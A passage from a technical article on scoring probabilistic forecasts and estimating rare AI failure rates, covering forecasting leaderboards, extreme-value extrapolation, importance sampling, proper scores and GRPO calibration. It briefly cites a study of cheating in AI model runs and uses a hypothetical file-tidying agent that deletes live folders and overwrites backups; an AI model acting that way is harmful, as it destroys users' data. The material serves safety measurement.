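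How much those thresholds should count depends on the decision. If a health service can treat at most 5,000 patients, it will respond the same way to a forecast of 100,000 and one of 10 million, so the evaluator can cap both forecasts and outcomes at 5,000. Someone who orders vaccine in proportion to the forecast would waste a great deal of money on the higher one. The paper's subtitle is *More Capable Language Models Make Worse Forecasts When It Matters Most*. For measles, however, the researchers found that the more capable models' higher estimates tracked large outbreaks better and did worse in ordinary seasons. If preparing for large outbreaks matters most, this result contradicts the subtitle.

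One of their experiments does show a problem in typical cases. They tested two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, each before and after post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, on 100 simulated epidemics. At 210 days, the median CRPS of the raw models rose from about 190 for the smaller to 680 for the larger. For the assistants, it rose from 230 to 23,000. Because these are medians, a few overshoots can't explain such large increases.

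Yet growth ended in all of those epidemics. The researchers also chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because the growth trend had broken, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot say how often models fail in practice. Selecting cases this way creates the forecaster's dilemma in reverse. If growth continues in one of ten similar cases, an honest forecaster needs a high upper estimate. But if the test includes only the other nine, a forecaster who never expects growth to continue will score better.

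### Later results from replayed worlds

In November 2026 the same group published a larger study in *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026). They replayed each simulated world 1,000 times from the same starting point, with different random events. The replays gave the approximate probability of each outcome, so they could calculate a forecast's expected penalty instead of relying on one lucky or unlucky outcome.

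For quantities in Freeciv, the correlation between capability and performance was now +0.59. It was positive at every horizon, including the longest, turn 210, where the earlier study had found −0.36. The change may reflect differences between the studies rather than better models. The new questions about quantities leave out treasuries, the only quantity for which the reversal had been significant by itself. The team also chose different models and divided each score by the typical spread of outcomes for that kind of question, which limits the influence of questions with large numbers.

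The new study also included simulated epidemics, with the disease's parameters in the report. More capable models did better there too, with a correlation of +0.75, though based on only eight questions. This fits the earlier finding that models forecast epidemics better when they know what the numbers are. Together, these results suggest that the reversal is specific to certain quantities, horizons and ways of averaging.

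But the more capable models still did badly. In Freeciv, the best language model had a normalised CRPS of 0.402, measured relative to a perfect forecast (lower is better). A simple method that added the changes seen in other games to the current value scored 0.070. At 150 turns ahead, 56% of outcomes exceeded the models' 75th-percentile estimates, when at most 25% should have. In the measles data at 20 weeks, 82% did.

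Lee and colleagues also tested rare events, using an open-source version of the city-building game SimCity. They selected 940 questions about events that occurred in at most 5% of replays, such as some of the game's disasters. Selecting by probability avoids the forecaster's dilemma, because they kept each question whether or not the event would happen in any particular replay. The events had an average probability of 1.5%, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models exaggerated the probabilities less. No model beat a constant forecast of 5%, though whoever sets that forecast has the advantage of knowing that every question is about a rare event.

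A test made up only of rare events favours forecasters who give low probabilities to everything. In Freeciv, the nine models that beat the historical frequencies on rare events also gave the lowest forecasts overall, and this hurt their scores on questions with probabilities between 5% and 95%. A test therefore needs to include both rare and common events and score them separately.

### How leaderboards reward a bet on one scenario

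On a leaderboard, as in any contest with one prize, forecasters can improve their chance of coming first by overstating their confidence, especially when many questions depend on the same event. Paleka and colleagues give the example of questions about American politics in 2025, written before the 2024 presidential election. An honest forecaster has to average over both possible winners, while one who assumes the same winner throughout will do very well half the time.

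In one example, a hidden coin sets the odds for every question. Each question has a two-thirds chance of resolving yes if the coin lands heads, and a one-third chance if it lands tails. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and gets an average log score of 0.69 (lower is better) whichever way the coin lands. A forecaster who assumes heads expects 0.64 if that is right and 0.87 if it is wrong. The honest forecaster has the better expected score, but against one rival who assumes heads and another who assumes tails, the honest forecaster comes first only about 4% of the time on 100 questions.

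When many outcomes depend on the same rare disaster, betting that it won't happen wins most often. Suppose forecasters on a leaderboard predict whether each of 100 banks will fail this year. There is a 10% chance of a financial crisis, in which each bank has a 50% chance of failing. Otherwise, each has a 2% chance. The honest forecast for each bank is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 2% = 6.8%.

| Forecaster | Brier score without a crisis | Brier score in a crisis | Long-run average | Chance of coming first |
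|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (6.8%) | 0.022 | 0.437 | 0.063 | 5% |
| Assumes no crisis (2%) | 0.020 | 0.480 | 0.066 | 85% |
| Assumes a crisis (50%) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 10% |

The honest forecaster has the best long-run average score but almost never tops the leaderboard. In most years the top spot would go to a forecaster who ignores the risk of a crisis, and after a crisis it would go to one who always predicts disaster.

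Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who deliberately shaped his answers to maximise his chance of finishing first. They consider it unclear whether language models do the same, since the models' forecasts are often inconsistent with one another. But if developers enter many models with different biases, the top scorer is likely to be a model whose bias happened to suit that year's events, even if none of the models was trying to win.

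Testing more forecasters makes it more likely that some will appear to beat the market by luck. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026. On prediction-market questions, none beat the market price they had been given once the analysis corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, a test with a 1% false positive rate would pick out about five "winners" from 500 forecasters who were no better than the price.

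Adding more questions reduces the incentive to distort forecasts if the questions are independent. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a perfect forecaster competing against 30 others on five questions. The forecaster had a 13.5% chance of finishing in the top three with honest forecasts, and a 17.3% chance after distorting two of them. The benefit of distorting a single forecast mostly disappeared after about ten questions. Adding more banks to the example above would not help, because they all depend on the same crisis.

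Paleka and colleagues recommend testing forecasters over several periods and reporting how much their scores vary. Each period needs its own forecast date, so that no single event affects them all. Over ten independent years in the bank example, the honest forecaster would have the best average about 65% of the time, because a single crisis puts them ahead. Organisers can also pay prizes in proportion to scores instead of ranks, which makes the average score matter again.

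Even without prizes, the way a platform averages scores over time can reward false alarms. Sempere and Lawsen found this on Good Judgment Open, a forecasting site that averaged each forecaster's Brier score over the days a question was open. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance of happening exactly two weeks after a question opens. The question closes if the disaster happens and otherwise stays open for a year. Forecasts from the first two weeks then make up the whole score if the disaster happens, but only 2/52 of it if not. This is outcome weighting with a weight of 26, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 2.6/(2.6 + 0.9), or 74%, during those two weeks. Dividing the sum of the daily scores by the full scheduled year in both cases would remove the incentive.

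### A procedure for testing a language model

An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by planning the test around both the ordinary cases and the tail:

1. **Choose the questions before the outcomes are known.** Include quantities that look stable as well as those that are growing fast, and keep every question, including those on which nothing happens. Tell the model what the numbers are, as a real user would.
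2. **Ask for a distribution that reaches the tail.** A forecast that stops at the 90% quantile can't show what the model thinks of a one-in-a-hundred event. Ask for the 95% and 99% quantiles too, or for the probability of passing several high levels.
3. **Score the whole distribution and several thresholds.** Compute the CRPS in raw units and on a log scale, and the Brier score at both ordinary and very high thresholds. If forecasts above some level would all lead to the same decision, set a cap there in advance. If the rankings differ, check whether a few overshoots are responsible.
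4. **Report the tail separately.** *Distributional Forecasting of EU Asylum Applications with Dynamic Multivariate Count Models* (2026) gives the CRPS alongside a score for the upper quantiles and the pinball loss at the 95% quantile. Compute such scores over all cases, and add the share of outcomes above each high quantile.
5. **Include a simple rival.** Past changes in similar series, or the historical frequency of the event, show whether the best language model is good enough to use.
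6. **Repeat the test from several start dates.** Group questions that depend on the same event, and publish the score for each period as well as the overall ranking.

The fourth step matters even when every question is yes/no. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but gives 50% for each of the others gets an average Brier score of 0.125, where lower is better. One who gives 5% for each rare event but lowers the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 averages about 0.10. A modest improvement on the common events therefore helps the overall average more than perfect prediction of the rare ones.

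## Measuring how often an AI model fails when failures are too rare to observe

A developer deciding whether to release an AI model needs to know how often it will fail severely. If severe failures are rare, running the model many times and counting them will usually give a count of zero, which is consistent with a wide range of failure rates.

### What a clean test shows

If a model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. If the true rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%.

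| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

A billion queries is less than a day's use of the most popular models. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs once in a million messages happens about 2,500 times a day. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) stresses the difference between a model that is 99.9% reliable and one that is 99.999% reliable. The first fails 100 times as often, but both will usually complete a few hundred trials without a failure.

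The true rate could be far below the upper bound, or even zero, so the bound is not an estimate. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) write that "zero is not a rate" in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They cite a study that found no cases of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs of an OpenAI model, which by the rule of three is compatible with a rate as high as 0.11%. In their main example, they trained a model to write safer code for checking passwords and similar secrets. About 2,000 runs each of the original and the retrained model typically produced no failures, so the test could not show whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand runs to show that the training had helped.

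The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble actual use. A test that runs each of 30 prompts 100 times has 3,000 trials but samples only 30 prompts. Even if the model never fails in this test, it could still reliably fail on up to about 10% of other prompts.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

A model that answers a query safely once may still have a small chance of answering it harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave Meta's Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it responded once to each, but 74% at least once in 10,000 attempts. Each query's failure probability is therefore more informative than whether a single response failed.

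Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast the riskiest query in a much larger set:

1. Estimate the probability p that the model fails on each test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
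4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n and convert the score back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail takes one of three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, in which the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises.

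Suppose the riskiest 1% of test queries have failure probabilities of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 0.1% have failure probabilities of at least one in 10,000. The exponent of ten has gone from −6 to −4, so it has been multiplied by two thirds. On the fitted line, every further tenfold increase in queries multiplies it by two thirds again. The riskiest of 10,000 queries should then have a failure probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1.7%. But if the second measurement had been three in 100,000 instead of one in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have been 0.27%. The forecasts are therefore sensitive to which few queries happen to be the riskiest in the test.

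Jones and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's Claude models, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. Underestimates give false reassurance, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

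Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful text, which the researchers could calculate from the model's word probabilities without waiting for the text to appear. Real failures, however, can be worded in many ways. A smaller test that sampled actual responses also gave accurate forecasts, but it required much more computation.

The riskiest query also accounts for only part of the total risk. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing, no single query looks alarming, but the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk too, by combining the measured probabilities with the extrapolated ones.

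They extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 test queries to a billion requires six. They consider the longer extrapolation feasible, but a line fitted to the ten riskiest test queries can't account for a kind of query that the test lacks. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* finds that the method usually forecasts too much risk, but can forecast too little when the test misses a rare group of queries with a high failure rate. For example, suppose one query in 10,000 is of a kind on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of including none of these, but a billion queries would include about 100,000 of them and produce about 50,000 failures.

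Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers did. Even small differences may matter. Angell and colleagues had another model reword their test queries without changing the meaning, and found that the failure probability could change by several orders of magnitude.

### Sampling from a model that fails more often

The second approach is importance sampling. The evaluator makes an altered copy of the model that fails more often, samples its outputs, and corrects for the alteration. If the deployed model gives output x the probability p(x) and the altered copy gives it q(x), the estimated failure rate from k samples is

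(1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where h(x) is 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise. A failure that the copy makes 1,000 times as likely counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average is then correct in the long run, provided that the copy can produce every failure the deployed model can.

A hypothetical agent that tidies a company's files deletes a live folder in 0.002% of runs and overwrites the backups in 0.008%, so its total failure rate is 0.01%. The table shows what an evaluator would typically find in 500 runs of the agent and of three altered copies.

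| | Deployed agent | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of deleting a folder | 0.002% | 4% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of overwriting backups | 0.008% | 16% | 0 | 0.001% |
| Weight of each deletion | 1 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Weight of each overwriting | 1 | 0.0005 | – | 8 |
| Typical estimate from 500 runs | 0 | 0.01% | 0.002% | 0.002% |

Copy 1 produces about 100 failures in 500 runs. Each has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500, or 0.01%, with a typical relative error of about 9%. Testing the deployed agent directly would take more than a million runs to be as precise.

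Copy 1 is an ideal case because it makes both failures more likely by the same factor. With real models, Angell and colleagues estimated failure rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, and needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query. At a failure rate of one in 10,000, those samples would contain only about one failure, so the check is much stronger for rates of one in 1,000 and above.

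Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion, using events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as whether a certain word appears. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of repeated estimates from a small model were, on average, within a factor of about 16 of the truth. These estimates are imprecise, but far more informative than a test of any practical size that finds no failures.

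Importance sampling also depends on recognising failures reliably. With Copy 1, a safe run has a weight of about 1.25. If the evaluator mistakes one safe run for a failure, the estimate rises by about 1.25/500, or 0.25 percentage points, which is 25 times the true rate. Angell and colleagues used language models to judge the outputs, and acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

### Failures the sampler never visits

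Copy 2 never overwrites the backups, so the estimate from it is a fifth of the true rate, and more runs don't correct this. The error is also hidden in the results, because the copy produces about 100 failures, all with the same weight, which makes the estimate look precise.

Copy 3 can overwrite the backups, so its estimate is correct in the long run. But it has only a 0.5% chance of overwriting them in 500 runs, so the estimate is nearly always 0.002% and jumps to about 1.6% when an overwriting does appear. Angell and colleagues mix the altered model with the original so that no failure has a probability of exactly zero, which rules out Copy 2 but not Copy 3.

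Long outputs make the problem worse because a text's weight is the product of its words' weights. If the altered copy gives each word of a 200-word failure a probability 5% too low, the text's weight is about 28,000. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator cannot use the observed weights to certify that the sampler covers the failures it has not produced.

Changing the definition of failure can have the same effect. Liu and colleagues built samplers for highly toxic stories, then reused the samples to estimate how often the model wrote stories that met looser definitions. Estimates from two reweighting methods were within 8% of the true rate under the original definition, but about 60% too low under the loosest one. Their alternative method draws every word from the original model. It pauses partway through, copies the texts that seem to be heading towards a failure, and divides each text's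 weight among its copies. When it used the model's internal state to choose these texts, its estimates were within about 2% of the true rate under the loosest definition. But the gain in efficiency was modest. In another test, the best version needed about half as many samples as direct sampling, and one poorly guided version needed more than direct sampling.

Reichherzer and colleagues avoid some of the large errors by extrapolating instead of reweighting. They create a series of increasingly failure-prone models and measure the failure rate in those that fail often. The logarithm of the rate rises roughly linearly along part of the series, so they extend that line back to the deployed model. Their full method, which also uses reweighting, gave estimates within a factor of three of direct counts in 37 of 41 tests, for rates down to about one in 100,000. Reweighting was more accurate when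 failures took a single form, and extrapolation was safer when they took several.

Extrapolation still misses a failure that doesn't become more common along the series. A reader commenting on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a LessWrong post about a similar method, gives the example of a model that sometimes insults its users. The failure-prone versions say "numbskull" more often but not "buffoon". The line then reflects only the increase in "numbskull", so the estimated rate of insults is too low.

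An evaluator should therefore report the estimate alongside the upper bound from a direct test. If 3,000 runs of the deployed agent show no failures, the bound of 0.1% covers every kind of failure the evaluator would recognise, including those the altered copy never produces. Building several copies in different ways also helps, since a large disagreement between their estimates suggests that at least one is missing something.

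### Scoring the estimates

Researchers compare estimation methods by testing them on failures whose true rate they know from a very large number of direct samples. The Brier score is of little use here because it barely distinguishes between very small probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose the Shifted-Power Bregman loss. Like other proper scores for probabilities, it adds up errors over decision thresholds t with a chosen weight. For an estimate p,

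loss = ∫ (t − q) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, for t from q to p

The weight at threshold t is (t + ε)^(−α), where ε is a very small positive number. A larger α puts more weight on thresholds near zero, which increases the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates.

Setting ε = 0 and α = 2 gives the Itakura–Saito loss, q/p − ln(q/p) − 1. A tenfold underestimate has a loss of 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7, and a tenfold overestimate has a loss of 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The table compares other values of α, with each loss divided by q^(2−α) so that it depends only on the relative error.

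| α | Equivalent score for small probabilities | Tenfold underestimate | Tenfold overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Half the Brier score | 0.4 | 40.5 |
| 1 | Log score | 1.4 | 6.7 |
| 1.5 | – | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | Itakura–Saito | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 | – | 40.5 | 0.4 |

The Itakura–Saito loss thus reverses the log score's penalties, but it still doesn't reward exaggeration. Someone who thinks rates of one in 100,000 and one in 10 million are equally likely should expect the lowest loss from reporting the mean, about one in 200,000, whatever the value of α. The mean is also the right rate for predicting the number of failures in a billion queries.

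An estimate of zero has an infinite Itakura–Saito loss. A positive ε prevents this by making the weight at t = 0 finite, at ε^(−α). Unlike a floor, it keeps the loss strictly proper. But the loss for an estimate of zero depends heavily on ε. With α = 2 and a true rate of one in a million, it is about 993 if ε is one in a billion, and about a million if ε is one in a trillion.

To average over many failures, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by q^(α−2−γ). With γ = 0, equal relative errors count about equally whatever the true rate, and a higher γ gives rarer failures more weight. They argue that this creates no incentive to misreport, because the exact rate still gets the best score. This is correct for an estimator that knows the rate, but not for one that is unsure of it, because the weight depends on the true rate and so distorts reports just as weighting by the outcome does. In the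 example of two equally likely rates, the best report falls from one in 200,000 to one in a million if α = 1.5 and γ = 0, and to about one in 5 million if α = 2 and γ = 1. Setting γ = α − 2 removes the weight and the distortion, so the plain Itakura–Saito setting, α = 2 and γ = 0, is a safe choice.

### How the choice of score changes the ranking

Parulekar and Liu compared methods for estimating how often a model, given random input, has a particular rare word as its top choice for the next word. The true rates ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Their method, splitting, breaks the rare event into a chain of more common steps and multiplies their probabilities. An older method, recombination, mixes parts of the model's internal states as if they were independent, and tends to overestimate the rate.

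| Size of model | Splitting, α = 1.5 | Recombination, α = 1.5 | Splitting, α = 2 | Recombination, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 17 | 67 | 670 | 8 |
| 2 layers | 51 | 54 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
| 4 layers | 28 | 47 | 4,547 | 857 |

Splitting performs better or nearly as well when both kinds of error are penalized equally, but much worse when underestimates are penalized more. Its estimates are less biased, but a few are much too low. At α = 2, an estimate 1,000 times too low has a loss of 992, while one 1,000 times too high has a loss of only 5.9, so a few severe underestimates can dominate the average. In the two-layer model, one of the eight kinds of input accounts for over 90% of each method's loss at α = 2. Two importance-sampling methods that searched for suitable inputs often returned zero and had the highest average losses under both settings.

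A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release would probably prefer recombination, because an underestimate could lead them to release a dangerous model. A developer deciding which of many possible failures to investigate first might prefer splitting, because false alarms would waste time.

The evidence for either choice is limited. The "true" rates came from about 4.3 billion samples, so a rate of one in a billion is based on about four observed events and has a typical error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu removed the least certain cases, splitting no longer consistently performed best at α = 1.5. They used only models with one, two or four layers, and their inputs were random words rather than real requests. They did not test whether the same ranking holds for large models, or for failures that develop over a whole response.

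## Using the score to train a model

A developer can use a score to train a forecaster as well as to judge one. Training adjusts a model until its average score on past cases is as good as possible. Every strictly proper score has the same optimum, the true probabilities. In their study of UK wind speeds, Wessel and colleagues explain that the choice between these scores is unimportant only when the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data to find them. Real models usually meet neither condition, so the choice of score determines where their errors fall.

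### Where an imperfect model goes wrong

Suppose 90% of days are dry, with a 0.1% chance of a flood, and 10% are wet, with a 5% chance. A simple model can tell the two apart, but its formula always makes the odds of a flood ten times as high on wet days, when the true ratio is about 53. Training can only raise or lower both forecasts together. With unlimited data, it gives these results:

| Score used in training | Forecast on dry days (truth 0.1%) | Forecast on wet days (truth 5%) |
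|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.48% | 4.6% |
| Log score | 0.32% | 3.1% |

Training on the Brier score produces a model that is nearly right on wet days but almost five times too high on dry ones. Training on the log score reduces the relative error on dry days but makes the model less accurate on wet days. A user with a decision threshold of 0.4% should prefer the log-trained model, because following the Brier-trained model would mean taking a needless precaution every dry day. If the user's threshold is 4%, they should prefer the Brier-trained model, because the log-trained model's forecasts never reach that threshold. Developers therefore have the same reason as evaluators to start from the decisions that depend on the forecast.

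The same happens with forecasts of quantities. Wessel and colleagues note that training on the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than training on the log score, which heavily penalises a forecast that gave almost no probability to what happened.

### Giving rare events extra weight, and correcting for it

If one training case in 1,000 is a disaster, a model can get a good average score while learning very little about disasters. Developers often respond by counting each disaster many times, copying the disasters, or discarding most ordinary cases. Each method multiplies the odds of a disaster in the training data by some factor w. The model then learns the inflated probability, for the same reason that outcome weighting rewards a forecaster for exaggerating.

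If the model's output is q, the actual probability is

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

The formula divides the odds by w. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 similar logs from AI agents led to an incident, so the true rate is 1%. With w = 100, the incidents count as 100,000 cases against 99,000 harmless ones, and the model learns to output 50.25%. The formula then gives 0.5025 / (0.5025 + 100 × 0.4975), which is the true rate of 1%.

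An experiment with gene data shows that models do learn the artificial frequency. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to predict whether disrupting one gene strongly affects a given pattern of activity in a cell, using data selected so that half the cases were positive. The better training methods gave an average calibration error of 0.04 or less on new cases with the same even split. The resulting models are well calibrated if half of all such experiments have strong effects. If the real share were 1%, w would be 99, and an output of 50% would mean a 1% chance.

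The correction removes the inflation, but the weight still affects where an imperfect model goes wrong. Here is the flood model again, trained on the log score with each flood counted 100 times:

| Log score with floods weighted 100 | Dry days (truth 0.1%) | Wet days (truth 5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 18% | 69% |
| After correction | 0.22% | 2.2% |

The corrected forecast is closer to the truth than the forecast from unweighted training on dry days, and further from it on wet days. For a model that can shift all its odds by a constant factor, as this one can, weighting and then correcting is equivalent to training on a different proper score. This score multiplies the log score's weight at each decision threshold c by w / (1 + (w − 1)c). With w = 100, this factor is about 50 at a threshold of 1% and 2 at 50%. Weighting and then correcting can therefore suit a developer who cares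 about cheap precautions against rare disasters. If the developer only wants the system to raise more alarms, they can train it without weights and lower the probability that triggers an alarm.

The correction works when the developer knows w, w depends only on the outcome, and the model has learned the weighted data well. It fails if the developer kept every harmless log that looked suspicious but only one in 1,000 of the other harmless logs, because no single w then applies. The developer could fix this by using w = 1 for the suspicious logs and w = 1,000 for the rest, as long as they can still tell the two groups apart. Artificial disasters made by blending real ones are harder to correct for, because they change both what disasters look like in the training data and how common they are.

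Rounding can also spoil the result. Bereket and Leskovec's model gave whole percentages from 1 to 99. With w = 1,000, an output of 98% corresponds to a probability of 4.7% and an output of 99% to 9.0%, so no output could represent a probability between 4.7% and 9.0%, or above 9.0%.

The formula also cannot make up for a lack of disasters. Repeating four floods 1,000 times adds no new information about floods, and a flexible model may memorise those four days. It will then give them a flood probability of nearly 100% and give the next flood nearly zero, which dividing the odds by w lowers further. The developer should therefore check the corrected forecasts on new cases, with disasters as rare as they are in reality.

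### Outcome weights hidden in the training method

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train language models to forecast. The model writes its reasoning and a probability, the score serves as a reward, and training makes highly rewarded responses more likely. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, the model answers each question several times. The standard version subtracts the average reward for that group of answers from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation.

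Subtracting the average reward is harmless because it doesn't change the direction of the expected update. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a group of G answers, it only multiplies that update by 1 − 1/G. Dividing by the standard deviation is different. The spread of the rewards depends on the outcome, so dividing by it weights each outcome by the inverse of that spread.

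Suppose the evidence supports an 80% chance, and the model's answers are evenly split between 70%, 80% and 90%. Under the log score, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10 if the event happens and 0.45 if it doesn't. Dividing the rewards by these standard deviations gives the event about 4.4 times the weight of the non-event. Training then pushes the model towards 95% instead of 80%, according to Ye and colleagues' formula, which holds for large groups. The imbalance grows as the answers move up, so the model becomes more and more overconfident.

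For rare events, the same mechanism pushes forecasts towards zero. If the evidence supports 1% and the answers are evenly split between 0.5%, 1% and 2%, the rewards vary about 90 times as much when the event happens as when it doesn't. Training then pushes the model towards a forecast of about 0.01%. The Brier score gives nearly the same result. A developer who chose a proper score to get honest estimates of small risks would be training the model to treat those risks as negligible.

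Bereket and Leskovec found this overconfidence in practice. In a simulation with 20 kinds of question, standard GRPO drove every forecast to 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest values allowed, depending on whether the true rate was below or above 50%. The calibration error was 0.24, but less than 0.01 for the same method without the division. On the gene data, the errors were 0.29 with the division and 0.04 without it. Accuracy was almost the same in each comparison, so a developer who measured only accuracy would not have noticed the overconfidence.

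Ye and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, which searched old news for evidence before forecasting events from the prediction market Polymarket. They used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2 for questions with several options. With a log-score reward, removing the division improved this score from 0.779 to 0.687. With a Brier reward, it improved from 0.763 to 0.673, but about half of that gain came from fewer unusable answers. The log-reward comparison is cleaner because the two versions gave similar numbers of unusable answers. In these runs the division made forecasts too confident, but they also show that with more than two possible outcomes it can flatten a forecast or shift probability between options. Removing the division fixes each of these problems.

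Outcome weights can also arise when an agent forecasts repeatedly during a task. Raghu and colleagues score an agent's estimate of its chance of success at every step, and prove that a weighted sum of these scores is strictly proper if the evaluator fixes positive weights in advance. But their default weights depend on how many steps the task took. If successes take 5 steps and failures take 20, the first forecast has a weight of 0.33 in a success and 0.095 in a failure. An agent with a 50% chance of success would then get its best expected score by reporting 78%. The evaluator can avoid this problem by basing the weights on the maximum number of steps allowed and not rescaling them when a task ends early.

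### One language model, five proper rewards

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of proper score matters. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes/no questions drawn from news events, each with articles published before the forecast date. They ran the training once for each of five rewards, with the same data and settings and without the division by the standard deviation. They then tested each version by having it answer 965 new questions five times each.

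Two of the rewards came from the beta family, in which two parameters control the weight on each decision threshold. Beta(2,8) centres the weight on low thresholds, averaging 20%, and Beta(8,8) concentrates it around 50%. The fifth reward, the spherical score, is another bounded proper score. In the table, discrimination is the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that didn't. Lower is better in the other columns.

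| Reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| Before training | 0.1861 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

Each reward improved the model on all four measures. The log-trained and Brier-trained versions each came first on the score they were trained on, but only by small margins. When the team trained each version three times, the log-trained models had a slightly better average Brier score, 0.1651 against 0.1662. Single runs ranged from 0.1635 to 0.1682, and the Brier scores in the first four rows of the table all fall within that range.

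Beta(8,8) did noticeably worse, perhaps because it barely distinguishes a 5% forecast from a 15% one. It gives thresholds below 20% only about 0.4% of its total weight. Only 27% of the training events happened, so many questions called for forecasts in that range. This explanation is plausible but untested, and the Beta(8,8) result comes from a single training run.

A difference between the log and Brier rewards did persist across the repeated runs. According to a statistical model of the errors, the Brier-trained forecasts contained more information about the outcomes, while the log-trained ones had less random noise. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, so a developer who can collect several answers to each question may have reason to prefer the Brier reward. Taking the median of five answers improved the Brier-trained model's score to 0.1610 and the log-trained model's to 0.1627,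 though these figures come from one run each.

The experiment provides little evidence about rare events, because the events in it happened 27% of the time and Turtel and colleagues raised every forecast below 0.1% to 0.1%. Beta(2,8) gives thresholds below 1% only a third of the share of weight that the Brier score does, although it sounds suited to rare events. A training set of the same size would contain about seven disasters if each had a 0.1% chance of happening.

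Training on probabilities instead of outcomes might help with this shortage. One in six is the correct forecast for rolling a four on a die, but after any single roll, some wrong forecast would have earned a better reward. To test the effect of this noise, Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, trained a small model on school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75. Levy then randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 60, for example, had a 60% chance of becoming 100. In one run, the model did nearly as well as with the real answers, but in another, with different random draws, it performed more like a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

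Levy therefore used current prices on Polymarket as training targets for real events. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, matched market prices more closely than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows agreement with the market, not necessarily accuracy. A price of one cent on the dollar gives the model information about a rare event even if the event never happens, but the model also learns the market's mistakes.

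### What a floor does to the log score

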